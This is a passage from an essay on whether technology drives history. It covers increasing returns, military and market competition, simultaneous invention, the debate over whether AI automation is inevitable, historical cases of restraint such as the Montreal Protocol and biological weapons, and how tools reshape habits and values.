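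Early accidents and decisions therefore matter more than they would without increasing returns. Suppose a government wants A to win. It can pay the first two people to choose A, which will cost at most about 3.5 in the units of the first example and raise A's chance of winning to 70 per cent. If it waits until B is 20 ahead, it will have to pay sixteen people in a row to cut that lead to 4. This will cost at least 68, even if all sixteen already prefer A. A will then have only a 10 per cent chance of winning.

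Arthur therefore advised governments that clearly favoured one technology to act at the outset. But they may not yet know which technology deserves support. Scholars of technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma. Remington could have changed its keyboard very cheaply in 1873, but touch typing, which made the layout so hard to abandon, was still more than a decade away.

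## Does competition force societies to adopt new technologies?

States and firms that choose the wrong technology may lose out to rivals, a risk that people in Arthur's model don't face. A state that does without a new weapon may lose territory to a neighbour that has it, and a firm that keeps its old machines may lose customers to one that buys better ones. If such losses are common enough, the societies that survive will tend to use similar technologies, even if many would have preferred something else.

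### Dafoe's explanation

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, developed this idea in a 2015 article. He complained that scholars mostly used "technological determinism" as a label for views they wanted to dismiss.

In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe described several claims that go under that name. The easiest to accept, which he calls technological politics, is Winner's idea that a design can serve political aims. His example is the straight boulevards of Paris, which planners built partly so that cavalry could reach rioters. He also includes Hughes's technological momentum and the unintended consequences that Winner calls drift. The most ambitious claims concern centuries-long trends, such as the rising speed of transport, that seem to continue whatever particular people decide.

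Dafoe notes that scholars who study individual decisions usually reach constructivist conclusions, while those who study long periods tend to reach determinist ones. To explain how both can be right, he imagines scientists who study waves. Some have found that wind makes ripples and others that thrown stones do, and they all laugh at a colleague who says the water rises and falls with the Moon. The colleague is right about tides, even if nobody yet knows how the Moon could move water.

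Some of the trends Dafoe mentions, such as the height of the tallest buildings and the most energy that any civilisation can use, are weaker evidence than they look. They measure only the society that has gone furthest, so they can rise for centuries while most societies build no higher and use no more energy. Evidence that societies are forced to adopt new technologies has to come from those that are not in the lead.

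Dafoe's mechanism, military-economic adaptationism, works like natural selection. Societies differ in the technologies they use and in how they organise people around them, and some of these combinations bring more wealth or military power than others. A society with a weaker combination may be conquered by a stronger rival, copy that rival, or keep its old ways while its wealth and influence shrink. In each case the more powerful combination spreads. An old objection to determinism is that a new technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe answers that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

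He treats this as a special case of a general theory of selection. When competition is weak, local tastes and politics can decide which technologies survive, and constructivists will describe the result well. Fewer choices survive as competition gets stronger.

Governments usually copy their rivals before losing a war, because they can see defeat coming. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a government buys tanks because it fears its neighbour, there may never be a war for a historian to cite as evidence. Dafoe admits that an ideology of military greatness could equally explain the purchase.

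### A game with two states

A simple game shows how competition can push two states into an outcome neither wants. States A and B each decide whether to adopt a new weapon. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B abstains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A adopts | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B abstains, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by abstaining. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 1 by abstaining. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by adopting, and the same is true of B. Both therefore adopt and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had adopted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

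Now suppose that any state that adopts the weapon loses *c* from its payoff. If B abstains, A gets 4 − *c* by adopting and 3 by abstaining. If B adopts, A gets 2 − *c* by adopting and 1 by abstaining. Adopting is still better if *c* is less than 1, but if *c* is more than 1, abstaining is better whatever the other state does, and both get 3. The weapon and the states haven't changed, so the compulsion came from the payoffs, which an agreement can change by penalising adopters. The penalty has to be likely as well as large. A penalty of 3 works if adopters have an even chance of incurring it, because the expected loss is 1.5, but it fails if the chance is one in four, because the expected loss is only 0.75.

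Repeating the game can have a similar effect without a penalty. Suppose the states play the original game every year, and each abstains until the other adopts, after which it adopts for good. A state that breaks the truce gets 4 instead of 3 in the first year, but 2 instead of 3 in every later year. It benefits only if it cares less about all the later years together than about the first. That could be true of a government that expects to fall soon, or one that thinks a year's lead would let it win a war outright.

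The risk of conquest makes restraint harder to maintain. Suppose a state that abstains alone is overrun by its rival and gets 0 instead of 1, and adopting takes 1.5 off a state's payoff. If B abstains, A should abstain too, since it gets 3 rather than 2.5. But if B adopts, A should adopt, since it gets 0.5 rather than 0. Both abstaining and both adopting are now stable, so the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. Two states that would both rather abstain may adopt because they don't trust each other.

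Many technologies don't fit any of these versions. A railway is useful to a country even if its neighbours have railways too, so all countries may be better off when they all build one. It then seems odd that a government would need pressure from a rival to build one.

### Two centuries of adoption

The political scientist Helen Milner and the data journalist Sondre Solstad argue that foreign threats make governments less likely to obstruct new technology. New technology usually harms somebody at home, and those people press the government to obstruct it. When foreign rivals are more threatening, obstruction becomes riskier for the government and less attractive to the technology's opponents, who would also suffer if their country lost a war.

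In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad (2021) tested this on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They measured how fast each country's per-person use of each technology grew. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the country that used it most, because otherwise a country that gave up telegrams for telephones would have seemed to be falling behind.

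They measured competition by how unevenly states shared six resources: total population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. They expected more competition when no small group of states held most of these. In their main analysis of 82,567 observations, a fall in concentration of one standard deviation raised the average growth in use from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year. At the faster rate, use per head doubles in a little over twelve years instead of sixteen.

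This effect on speed is large, but it does not show that competition is the only reason countries adopt technology. On the same estimate, a one-standard-deviation rise in concentration would slow growth to about 2.9 per cent a year, so technology use would keep growing in a less competitive world. Milner and Solstad did not try to explain why some countries adopt technology faster than others or why some technologies spread faster.

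The number of observations makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Concentration has only one value a year, shared by every country, so there are fewer than 200 values, and those from neighbouring years are similar. When Milner and Solstad averaged adoption over the whole world for each year, they still found a clear link between concentration and adoption, but it shrank by about a third once they accounted for the spread of democracy. Accounting for other slow changes might shrink it further.

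The direction of cause is also uncertain. Drezner (2019) argues in *Technological change and international relations* that technology and world politics affect each other. Milner and Solstad found that past concentration helped predict later adoption, but past adoption did not help predict concentration. They acknowledge that this timing evidence can't establish cause. Their measure of concentration includes steel and energy, which depend on technology, but the result held when they left these out. In support of their explanation, the link between concentration and adoption became about 20 per cent stronger when they dropped televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat.

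Their historical example is Sweden, whose parliament had debated and rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years. Some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera, while large landowners feared the political effects of industry. Count Adolph von Rosen twice obtained royal permission to build railways with private money, but failed both times. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, more than a thousand miles away. Johan August Gripenstedt, a future finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to pay for the main lines. By the early 1870s, these lines were taking almost 15 per cent of government revenue.

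The case supports the idea that fear of other states can overcome resistance at home. Swedes had long known that trains could carry troops, so the change can't be explained by their discovering this use. But the case fits the statistical measure less well. Concentration had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853, which on Milner and Solstad's estimate would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year, so the politicians were probably reacting to the war instead.

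### Markets as the force

Robert Heilbroner, the example of law-like determinism in the review of Bimber's argument, thought the pressure came from markets. In *Do Machines Make History?*, Heilbroner (1967) began by arguing that technologies arrive in a rough order. His evidence included simultaneous inventions and the fact that no one experimented with electricity in 1500. A society needs both enough knowledge and enough skill to take the next step. James Watt and Matthew Boulton understood their steam engine, for example, but had difficulty making a piston that fitted its cylinder.

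This order limits what a society can build next, but doesn't explain why a society would build it. Heilbroner thought capitalism supplied the reason. Suppose every mill makes cloth at a cost of 10 a piece, and one owner buys a machine that cuts the cost to 8. She can sell at 9 and still make a profit, while her rivals lose 1 on every piece they sell at that price. They have to buy the machine, find another advantage or close.

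Heilbroner therefore limited his determinism to capitalist societies. In a later essay, quoted in the criticalmaas blog post *No True Scotland*, he wrote that an "economic force field" makes the path of technical change easier to explain in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. The historian Peter Perdue replied that agrarian societies also changed their technology and that the Industrial Revolution was less of a break than people assume.

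Military competition may explain some cases that market competition doesn't, such as Soviet industrialisation. Stalin said in 1931 that his country was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and would not survive unless it caught up in ten. Dafoe's theory has the advantage of covering both military and market competition.

Firms usually have a government above them that can change what they gain by competing. In 1833, for example, the British Parliament banned most textile mills from employing children under nine. A mill owner who disliked using such young workers could then stop without losing business to British rivals who carried on, at least where inspectors enforced the law. States have no government above them, so they have to make and enforce their own agreements.

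### Japan after 1853

Dafoe looked for a society that had deliberately gone against what military competition favoured, and chose Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, preserved a social order with the samurai at the top, severely limited foreign contact and brought gun-making under central control. Japan fell a long way behind Europe in weapons, but its feudal domains still had matchlocks in the nineteenth century, so Dafoe goes too far when he says in the interview that the country lost the technology of firearms.

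In July 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. He said he would return for an answer with more ships, and when he did in 1854, the shogunate agreed to open two ports. In 1863 British ships bombarded Kagoshima, the capital of the Satsuma domain, and the next year a fleet from four Western powers destroyed the coastal guns of the Chōshū domain. Both domains bought Western weapons, and in 1868 their leaders overthrew the shogunate in the name of the emperor Meiji.

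Japan's new government opened a railway in 1872 and introduced conscription in 1873. Conscription ended the samurai's special position as warriors, and when some of them rebelled in 1877, the conscript army defeated them. In 1905 Japan won a war against Russia.

This is about as good a case for Dafoe's mechanism as history is likely to offer. The old order was stable until foreign ships arrived, and the reformers openly copied the countries that threatened them. But Dafoe chose this case because it was so clear, and he says that few others are. In most places, people had admired and imitated richer societies long before anyone threatened them, so it is harder to tell whether they copied out of fear or admiration.

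Britain defeated China in 1842, eleven years before Perry reached Japan, but the Qing government reformed more slowly than Japan's and lost a war to Japan in 1895. Dafoe's theory fits the defeat that resulted from China's slow reform, but it doesn't explain why two governments under similar pressure responded so differently. To explain that, we need to know who held power in each country and what they stood to lose.

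### How much does selection leave open?

Japan's isolation lasted for more than two centuries, helped by the sea around it. If competition can take that long to force a change, several generations are free to live as they choose in the meantime. Dafoe's example of British electricity also shows how slow it can be. He says that the local power systems Hughes described survived until a war made them too expensive. In the interview he names the Second World War, but in 1926 Parliament had already created the board that built the national grid. That was eight years after the end of the First World War, which had exposed the weakness of local supply.

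Selection also acts only on differences large enough to affect who wins. Russia built its railways to a gauge of five feet, while most of western Europe used 4 feet 8½ inches, and both could move armies. Competition may have required great powers to have railways, but it didn't require them to use the same gauge. Dafoe thinks people often exaggerate path dependence, because some technologies were much more viable than their rivals. That is probably true of steamships compared with sailing warships. It is less convincing where several designs perform about equally well, since competition doesn't favor any of them and early accidents may determine which one is adopted.

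We also can't disprove the theory if we call a technology advantageous just because the societies that had it won. Criticalmaas points out that complex states sometimes fell to rivals with simpler technology, such as the Sea Peoples, who attacked kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean in about 1200 BC. Archaeologists disagree about how much of the destruction those raiders caused, but the general point seems right. To test the theory fairly, we would have to specify which technologies are advantageous before looking at which societies won.

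The pressure also varies over time. Dafoe agrees that military competition has declined a great deal. Fear of a French invasion, for example, would be an implausible explanation for British housing policy. He adds that governments still respond strongly to claims that a rival is getting ahead. This is consistent with Milner and Solstad's finding that the speed of adoption depends on how competitive the world is at the time.

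Even when a society has no real choice about adopting a technology, it may have a choice about the institutions around it. Japan needed a modern army, but its leaders could choose which country's to use as a model, first France's and later Germany's. According to the Dupuy Institute, the military historian Trevor Dupuy thought that armies benefited from new weapons only if they also had suitable leadership and coordination between industry, science and the armed forces. Competition therefore puts some pressure on institutions too, because a state that buys the weapons without the organisation may still lose. But more than one form of organisation can work. The United States and the Soviet Union both ran steelworks and built nuclear weapons under very different laws on property and elections.

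Heilbroner made a similar distinction. He expected the computer to produce a society of technicians and bureaucrats, but said he could not tell whether a capitalist or a commissar would be in charge of them.

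## How far can societies choose or refuse technologies?

Competition can only spread technologies that somebody has invented. If inventions arrive in a fixed order whatever anyone decides, a government can do little except prepare for the next one. People have more say if the order can vary, or if a society can turn down an invention within its reach.

### Inventing the same thing twice

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both described a telephone in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once people had railways and electric motors. The technology writer Kevin Kelly quotes their question with approval, and he takes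 such cases to suggest that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear in a very similar order (Kelly 2010).

The list is uneven. Most of the entries are scientific discoveries, and only 13 are in the last group, which covers mechanical inventions such as the sewing machine and the reaper. It credits the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived about 1,800 years later and knew Archimedes' work. But many other entries are sound, and researchers have since found far more cases. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a dataset of 10,927 pairs of scientific papers that share credit for a discovery.

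These cases support a narrower conclusion than Kelly's. Bell and Gray had both been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire at the same time, and they drew on the same electrical science. This helps explain why they reached the telephone together, but they don't amount to two separate runs of history, because they lived in the same society and had the same tools and problems. People with other tools and problems might have made something else. A list of multiple inventions also can't include devices that people could have made but never did.

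The sociologist Robert Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that only one person seems to have made. He was more careful in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963). He wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers focus on the problem, but that this inevitability "holds only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they can't say how many researchers it takes to make a solution likely.

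A discovery can be nearly inevitable when many people are looking for it and unlikely when few are. Suppose that 1,000 discoveries are within reach, and that each would attract an average of *m* successful teams before news of a result stopped the others. If successes fall at random, following a Poisson distribution, the share of discoveries that nobody makes is e^(−*m*). With an average of one success, nobody makes 368 of the discoveries, one team makes another 368, and two or more teams make the remaining 264. Historians could then list hundreds of multiple discoveries even though more than a third of the possible discoveries had not happened. The number that nobody makes rises to 607 if the average is one half and drops to 50 if it is three. Merton used similar reasoning to warn funders that cutting "wasteful" duplicate research might mean that nobody solved the problem.

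The available estimates suggest that simultaneous discovery is less common than Merton thought. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), the economist Matt Clancy tentatively estimates that 2 to 3 per cent of scientific discoveries are made simultaneously, and that an invention has perhaps an 8 per cent chance of a second inventor within ten years. If that chance stayed the same in every decade, the chance of a second inventor would reach 50 per cent after about 83 years. The wait would probably be shorter if the original inventor had never lived, because people stop working on a problem once they hear that somebody has solved it. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy says that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and less common for others. This fits Merton's point about attention and supports the determinist's case, since many people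 are often trying to build the technologies that matter most to states and firms.

But a technology's prerequisites can exist for centuries before anyone invents it. The magazine Asterisk describes a chart of more than 1,550 technologies and the earlier ones they drew on. An hourglass needs blown glass, which glassmakers in the Middle East developed about 2,000 years ago. Water clocks, which work on a similar principle, are much older. Yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. The chart's creator doubts that anyone could use it to predict the next big technology.

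### Is the future already written?

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, think the course of technology is more or less fixed. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water.

Barnett and colleagues infer from two kinds of evidence that a problem often has only one efficient solution. The first is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, for example, independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. The second is the similarity of isolated societies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' ancestors and his own had been apart for more than 10,000 years, yet the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, money, tax officials and a hereditary nobility.

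Isolated societies provide better evidence in one respect, because their histories are much closer to being independent. People in both hemispheres developed farming, cities and writing without contact with each other. But as with railway time, the outcomes look most alike when we describe them loosely. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher who writes the blog criticalmaas, adds that the argument can become circular. If we count a society as a civilisation only when it has monuments, officials and an army, then all civilisations will have them. Cahokia, near modern St Louis, was a complex and powerful hierarchical society without writing. Surviving evidence may also mislead us. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, but the towers burned down completely after repeated lightning strikes. Historians who study mostly stone remains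 will tend to exaggerate how far societies converged on building in stone.

A determinist could reply that only societies close to industrialising are relevant. Maas answers that historians don't agree on what caused the Industrial Revolution. If the cause was cheap coal, mining technology mattered most, but if it was the exchange of ideas, printing did. He also thinks slowly changing societies may be better places to study an invention's effects, because the next invention takes longer to arrive. Premodern cases seem to be evidence of what is possible, but they are weaker evidence of what a state can safely do when it has powerful rivals.

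Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replies to Barnett and colleagues in *Technocalvinism*. He points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but made no carts, wagons or potter's wheels, although the Maya built a causeway more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals. The handcart is the better argument, since llamas lived in the Andes, far from Mesoamerica.

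Kelly argues on his blog, The Technium, that almost anything people can invent will exist at least once, if only as a prototype, but that few inventions will come into wide use. By this distinction, the invention of the wheel in Mexico may have been inevitable, but its wide use was not. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things that distant civilisations developed independently, but Ogburn thought that people had probably invented it only once.

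The absence of carts in Mesoamerica is evidence that more than one outcome was possible, but not that anybody chose this one. We have no record of Mesoamerican rulers considering carts and rejecting them. People can reach one of several possible outcomes without deciding on it, as the herders who took up snowmobiles did.

Drago's example of renewable energy is better evidence of deliberate steering. Governments subsidised wind and solar power for years when neither could compete with coal, partly to limit climate change. Larger production then helped make solar panels cheap, through the increasing returns that Arthur modelled. Renewables now provide about a third of the world's electricity, not close to half as Drago says, though his figure is roughly right for the European Union. Barnett and colleagues could argue that solar power would have become cheap eventually, but the subsidies probably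 brought this forward by years, which matters a great deal for the climate.

Barnett and colleagues themselves assume that timing matters. They argue that people should want full automation sooner because it would bring medical cures and great wealth, and that engineers should join their company, Mechanize. If engineers can bring a technology forward by joining a company, other people can presumably delay it by regulating that company or working on something else. Drago similarly says that nobody needs to recruit for a cause that is certain to succeed. Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer, since Mechanize wants to replace workers and Drago argues for AI tools that assist them.

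Clancy's view lies between theirs. *Are Technologies Inevitable?* starts from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's thought experiment of rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. Clancy argues that technology would develop very differently on a second run. There are vastly more ways to combine existing technologies than anyone could try, people explore them haphazardly, and the few combinations that get an early lead tend to keep it.

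But Clancy sees limits to this. If useful combinations are rare, different searches would end up in the same places. The regularities of nature are the same for everyone, so people can discover them by many routes. Inventors can also look ahead, unlike biological evolution. He concludes that policy can greatly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that major paradigms will probably appear sooner or later.

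This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, though it is a judgement based on several bodies of research, and no one has measured it directly. "Sooner or later" could also mean a very long time. People had been blowing glass for more than a thousand years before the hourglass appeared.

### Six attempts at restraint

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop, or to stop using, a technology that is within reach. Barnett and colleagues accept that restraint happens, but argue that it fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They say that countries could restrict nuclear power because they had other ways to make electricity, and that human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone much of an advantage. Their examples of failed restraint include Catholic monarchies that censored printing, Britain's ban on exporting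 industrial machinery, and American attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s.

Most of these were failures to contain a technology that already existed. Britain, for example, kept its machines and tried to stop other countries from getting them. Such cases show how hard containment is, which is a problem for any country that hopes its own restraint will keep a technology from everyone else. They aren't evidence of what happens when the countries that could develop a technology agree not to.

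Maas has compiled a preliminary list of about 160 cases in which people may have delayed, restrained or abandoned a technology. We can't use the list to estimate how often restraint succeeds, because he went looking for such cases and many still need investigation. The six cases below are among the best known.

| Technology | Advantage forgone | Substitutes | Verification | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
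| Human reproductive cloning | A genetic copy of a person | IVF and donated eggs or sperm, for most would-be parents | Weak, since a DNA test needs a suspected clone | Since 1997 | No confirmed birth |
| Nuclear power in Austria and Germany | Steady, low-carbon electricity | Coal, gas and hydropower, later wind and solar | Easy, since reactors are large and few | Austria since 1978, Germany since 2023 | Both do without it, but many countries do not |
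| Biological weapons | A cheap way to kill many people, but hard to control | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Very weak, since the treaty has no inspectors | United States since 1969, treaty in force since 1975 | The United States stopped, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Certain recombinant DNA experiments | A lead of some months in a new science | Other experiments | Informal, among a small number of laboratories | July 1974 to February 1975 | No known breach, then research under safety rules |
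| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Cheap, non-flammable coolants and propellants | Few at first, more after industry looked for them | Good, through trade records and air samples | Treaty signed in 1987 | Output of the controlled chemicals down by about 99 per cent |
| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | Greater firepower in war | Swords and bows, which were enough in peacetime | Official control of gunsmiths and registers of guns | Early 1600s to the 1850s | Slow development, but many guns remained |

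Nuclear power fits what Barnett and colleagues say about substitutes. In 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to start up a finished reactor at Zwentendorf, and 50.5 per cent voted against it. The country could leave the reactor idle because it had plenty of hydropower and could burn coal and gas. The vote is an unusually clear refusal, since Austria had already paid for the plant and only had to switch it on.

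The ozone case complicates the argument about substitutes. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, industry had no good replacement for many uses of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals it covered. DuPont, the largest producer, had wound down its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. The prospect of regulation therefore helped create the substitutes that made the treaty affordable. A government that judges a technology irreplaceable because nobody has yet developed an alternative may be giving up too early.

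The Montreal Protocol also changed what countries gained by staying out. It restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that didn't join, which worked like the penalty *c* in the game between two states. Richer members later helped poorer ones pay for the switch. Scientists could also detect cheating. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, though countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted.

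The treaty on biological weapons has no comparable system of inspections. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, partly because the weapons were slow and unpredictable and the United States already had nuclear weapons. The United States kept to that decision. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The absence of inspectors made this violation much easier to hide. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the truth until 1992.

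This case counts against the idea that rivals must always match each other, because the United States did without biological weapons for decades. Barnett and colleagues could reply that these weapons were never decisive for a country with a nuclear arsenal. But Soviet leaders had one too, and they thought biological weapons worth an enormous effort.

Scientists paused some recombinant DNA research, in which biologists join genes from different organisms, despite competing with one another. Merton cites a survey in which eminent American scientists named rivalry as their most common motive after curiosity. Yet when Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers in July 1974 to put off certain experiments, such as adding genes from tumour viruses to bacteria, nobody is known to have defied them. In February 1975, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed to resume most of the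 work with safety precautions. A researcher loses little from a few months' delay if rivals wait too, so the case is better evidence that scientists can coordinate a pause than that they could have given up the field.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer, but the technology may not have tempted many people. In *the myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf recalls a March 1998 magazine cover showing a blond child, with a caption in which she says she is a clone born in 1999. The article was fiction, but it came out a year after scientists in Scotland had announced Dolly, a cloned sheep, and some readers probably found the date believable. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Few doctors would take such risks with a child, and many countries have banned human cloning, although the United States has no federal law against it. Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys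 cloned by the same general method as Dolly in 2018, so the technical obstacles have shrunk. Barnett and colleagues are right that one generation is a short test of a technology whose benefits would take so long to appear.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

The history of firearms in Japan is often told as the most dramatic case of a society refusing a technology. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in huge numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that the Japanese then deliberately returned to the sword. He thought the samurai disliked a weapon that let a barely trained peasant kill a skilled warrior. He hoped the example would encourage people who wanted to control nuclear weapons.

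Later research has weakened this account. The domains kept matchlocks in their armouries, and farmers kept large numbers of guns to shoot animals or scare them away from crops. The historian David Howell has described how common guns were in the villages. Gunnery schools also kept teaching. The government did control gunsmiths and register weapons, but even a ruler with no objection to guns as such would have good reason to do that to prevent rebellion.

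Peace explains much of the rest. After the government put down a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries, so the domains had little reason to pay for better guns. The case still shows that a society can stop improving a military technology for a very long time, though Japan did so while nobody was threatening it.

### Can anyone recognise a decisive advantage beforehand?

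Drago calls the claim about decisive advantages unfalsifiable. If countries develop a technology, the claim's defenders can say that the advantage was decisive, and if countries give it up, they can say that it wasn't. This is a fair criticism of how Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear power and cloning, since they explain both after the event. But researchers could still test the claim using Maas's cases. They could give experts only documents written before each decision, then ask them to rate how large and quick the advantage looked and to say whether there were substitutes. If countries often gave up the technologies with the highest ratings, the claim would be false.

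People have often misjudged the value of technologies in their own time. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". If he had been right, Austria's refusal of nuclear power would have been extremely expensive. The value of a technology can also depend on what others do. Better guns would have done little for a Japanese lord in 1750, but his successors badly needed them a century later.

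Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the true test, and this case gives their argument more support. In March 1940, more than five years before the first explosion, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of one form of uranium could release as much energy as about 1,000 tons of dynamite. They expected the only effective defence to be the threat to reply with the same weapon. They got some details wrong, but they recognised a decisive advantage beforehand because it followed largely from physics and didn't depend on prices or on how people would choose to use the bomb.

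Even with nuclear weapons, most countries have shown restraint. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. Sweden ended its weapons programme, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built. Many of the countries that abstained had an ally to protect them, which partly substituted for having their own weapons, and inspectors check what most of them do with their nuclear material. A single society can therefore refuse even a decisive weapon under the right conditions, but keeping that weapon out of the world altogether is much harder, because every country would have to refuse it.

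The United States, the first country to build an atomic bomb, began its project largely out of fear that Germany would get one first. But by 1942 Germany had given up on building one in time for the war. When Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to fear, he left the project, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

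## What evidence shows people adapting to their tools?

Rotblat later wrote that most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide how to use their work. A minority had doubts but stayed, most often citing scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. Winner might say that the scientists kept the means after losing the original end, and found new ends for it. But the same facts fit people who had several goals all along and lost only one, so reverse adaptation is hard to identify in real people.

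People can adapt their behaviour, their skills or their ends to a tool. A driver who buys a navigation app changes her behaviour when she follows its routes. After some years she may be unable to cross town without it, which is a loss of skill. If she also comes to judge every journey by the minutes it takes and, even when she has no reason to hurry, avoids the coast road she used to enjoy, her ends have changed. Only this change of ends is reverse adaptation.

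Researchers can observe behaviour while people use a tool, but they have to take the tool away to measure skill. Goals are harder to study, because someone who works to improve a metric may only want the reward for it. A good test would be to remove the reward and see whether the person still tries to improve the metric.

### Housework and the plough

In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that appliances made individual household tasks easier without giving American housewives more free time. Washing machines made each load much easier, but families came to own more clothes and change them more often, and housewives took over washing that laundresses and commercial laundries had done. In 1974, the sociologist Joann Vanek had compared surveys of how women spent their time and reported that women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in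 the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s.

Those figures cover only women without jobs, and Vanek found that employed women did about half as much housework. The economist Valerie Ramey (2009) estimated that housework among all women of prime working age fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965 and by another twelve by 2005, while men's rose by thirteen over the whole period. Rising standards therefore took up much of the saved time for some decades, but not permanently.

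Wanting cleaner clothes looks like a change in people's goals, but the economic historian Joel Mokyr suggested that people wanted them because they had learned that germs cause disease. A mother who washed more for that reason still wanted healthy children and had only changed her mind about how to keep them healthy. Time surveys can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't record people's reasons.

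The evidence on ploughs comes closer to showing that a tool can change what people value. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, and the economist Ester Boserup suggested that men therefore took over the fields in societies that used ploughs, and that people there came to think women belonged at home. Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn (2013) tested this by linking records of how ethnic groups traditionally farmed to surveys of their descendants. Where ancestors used the plough, fewer women now work outside the home, and more people say that men should have priority when jobs are scarce. Societies that already favoured men might have been quicker to adopt the plough, so they also compared places by whether the soil and climate suited crops that benefit from ploughing, such as wheat, or crops that don't, such as millet. They found a similar pattern among the children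 of immigrants to Europe and the United States, who have probably never used a plough and face the same job market as their neighbours.

Here a belief about how people should live seems to have outlasted the tool by generations. But nobody recorded what these societies believed before they had ploughs, and other features of early farming may have mattered. In 2015 Casper Hansen and colleagues found that gender roles are also less equal in societies that adopted farming earlier. Even if Boserup was right, parents passed the new beliefs to their children over centuries, which is much slower than anything Winner described.

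### Rankings and value capture

Winner's examples were mostly organisations, and one of the best studies of organisations is about the ranking of American law schools that *US News & World Report* has published every year since 1990. A ranking counts as technique in Ellul's sense. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed more than 200 deans, other administrators and students about its effects. Because the ranking counted new students' test scores, schools moved scholarship money from applicants who needed it to applicants with high scores. Some steered weaker applicants into part-time courses, which the magazine left out of its calculation at the time. Others gave short-term jobs to their unemployed graduates so that they would count as employed.

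These schools changed their behaviour a great deal, but it is less clear that their deans changed their goals. Many deans told Espeland and Sauder that they thought the ranking was a poor measure but felt forced to respond, because a fall could mean fewer applicants and donations. In November 2022 Yale's law school, which had come first every year, announced that it would stop supplying data to the magazine. Harvard did the same that day, and many others followed. Their deans had evidently kept some view of their own about what a law school is for. However, leaving was easiest for schools with secure reputations, and the magazine kept ranking the schools that left, using public data.

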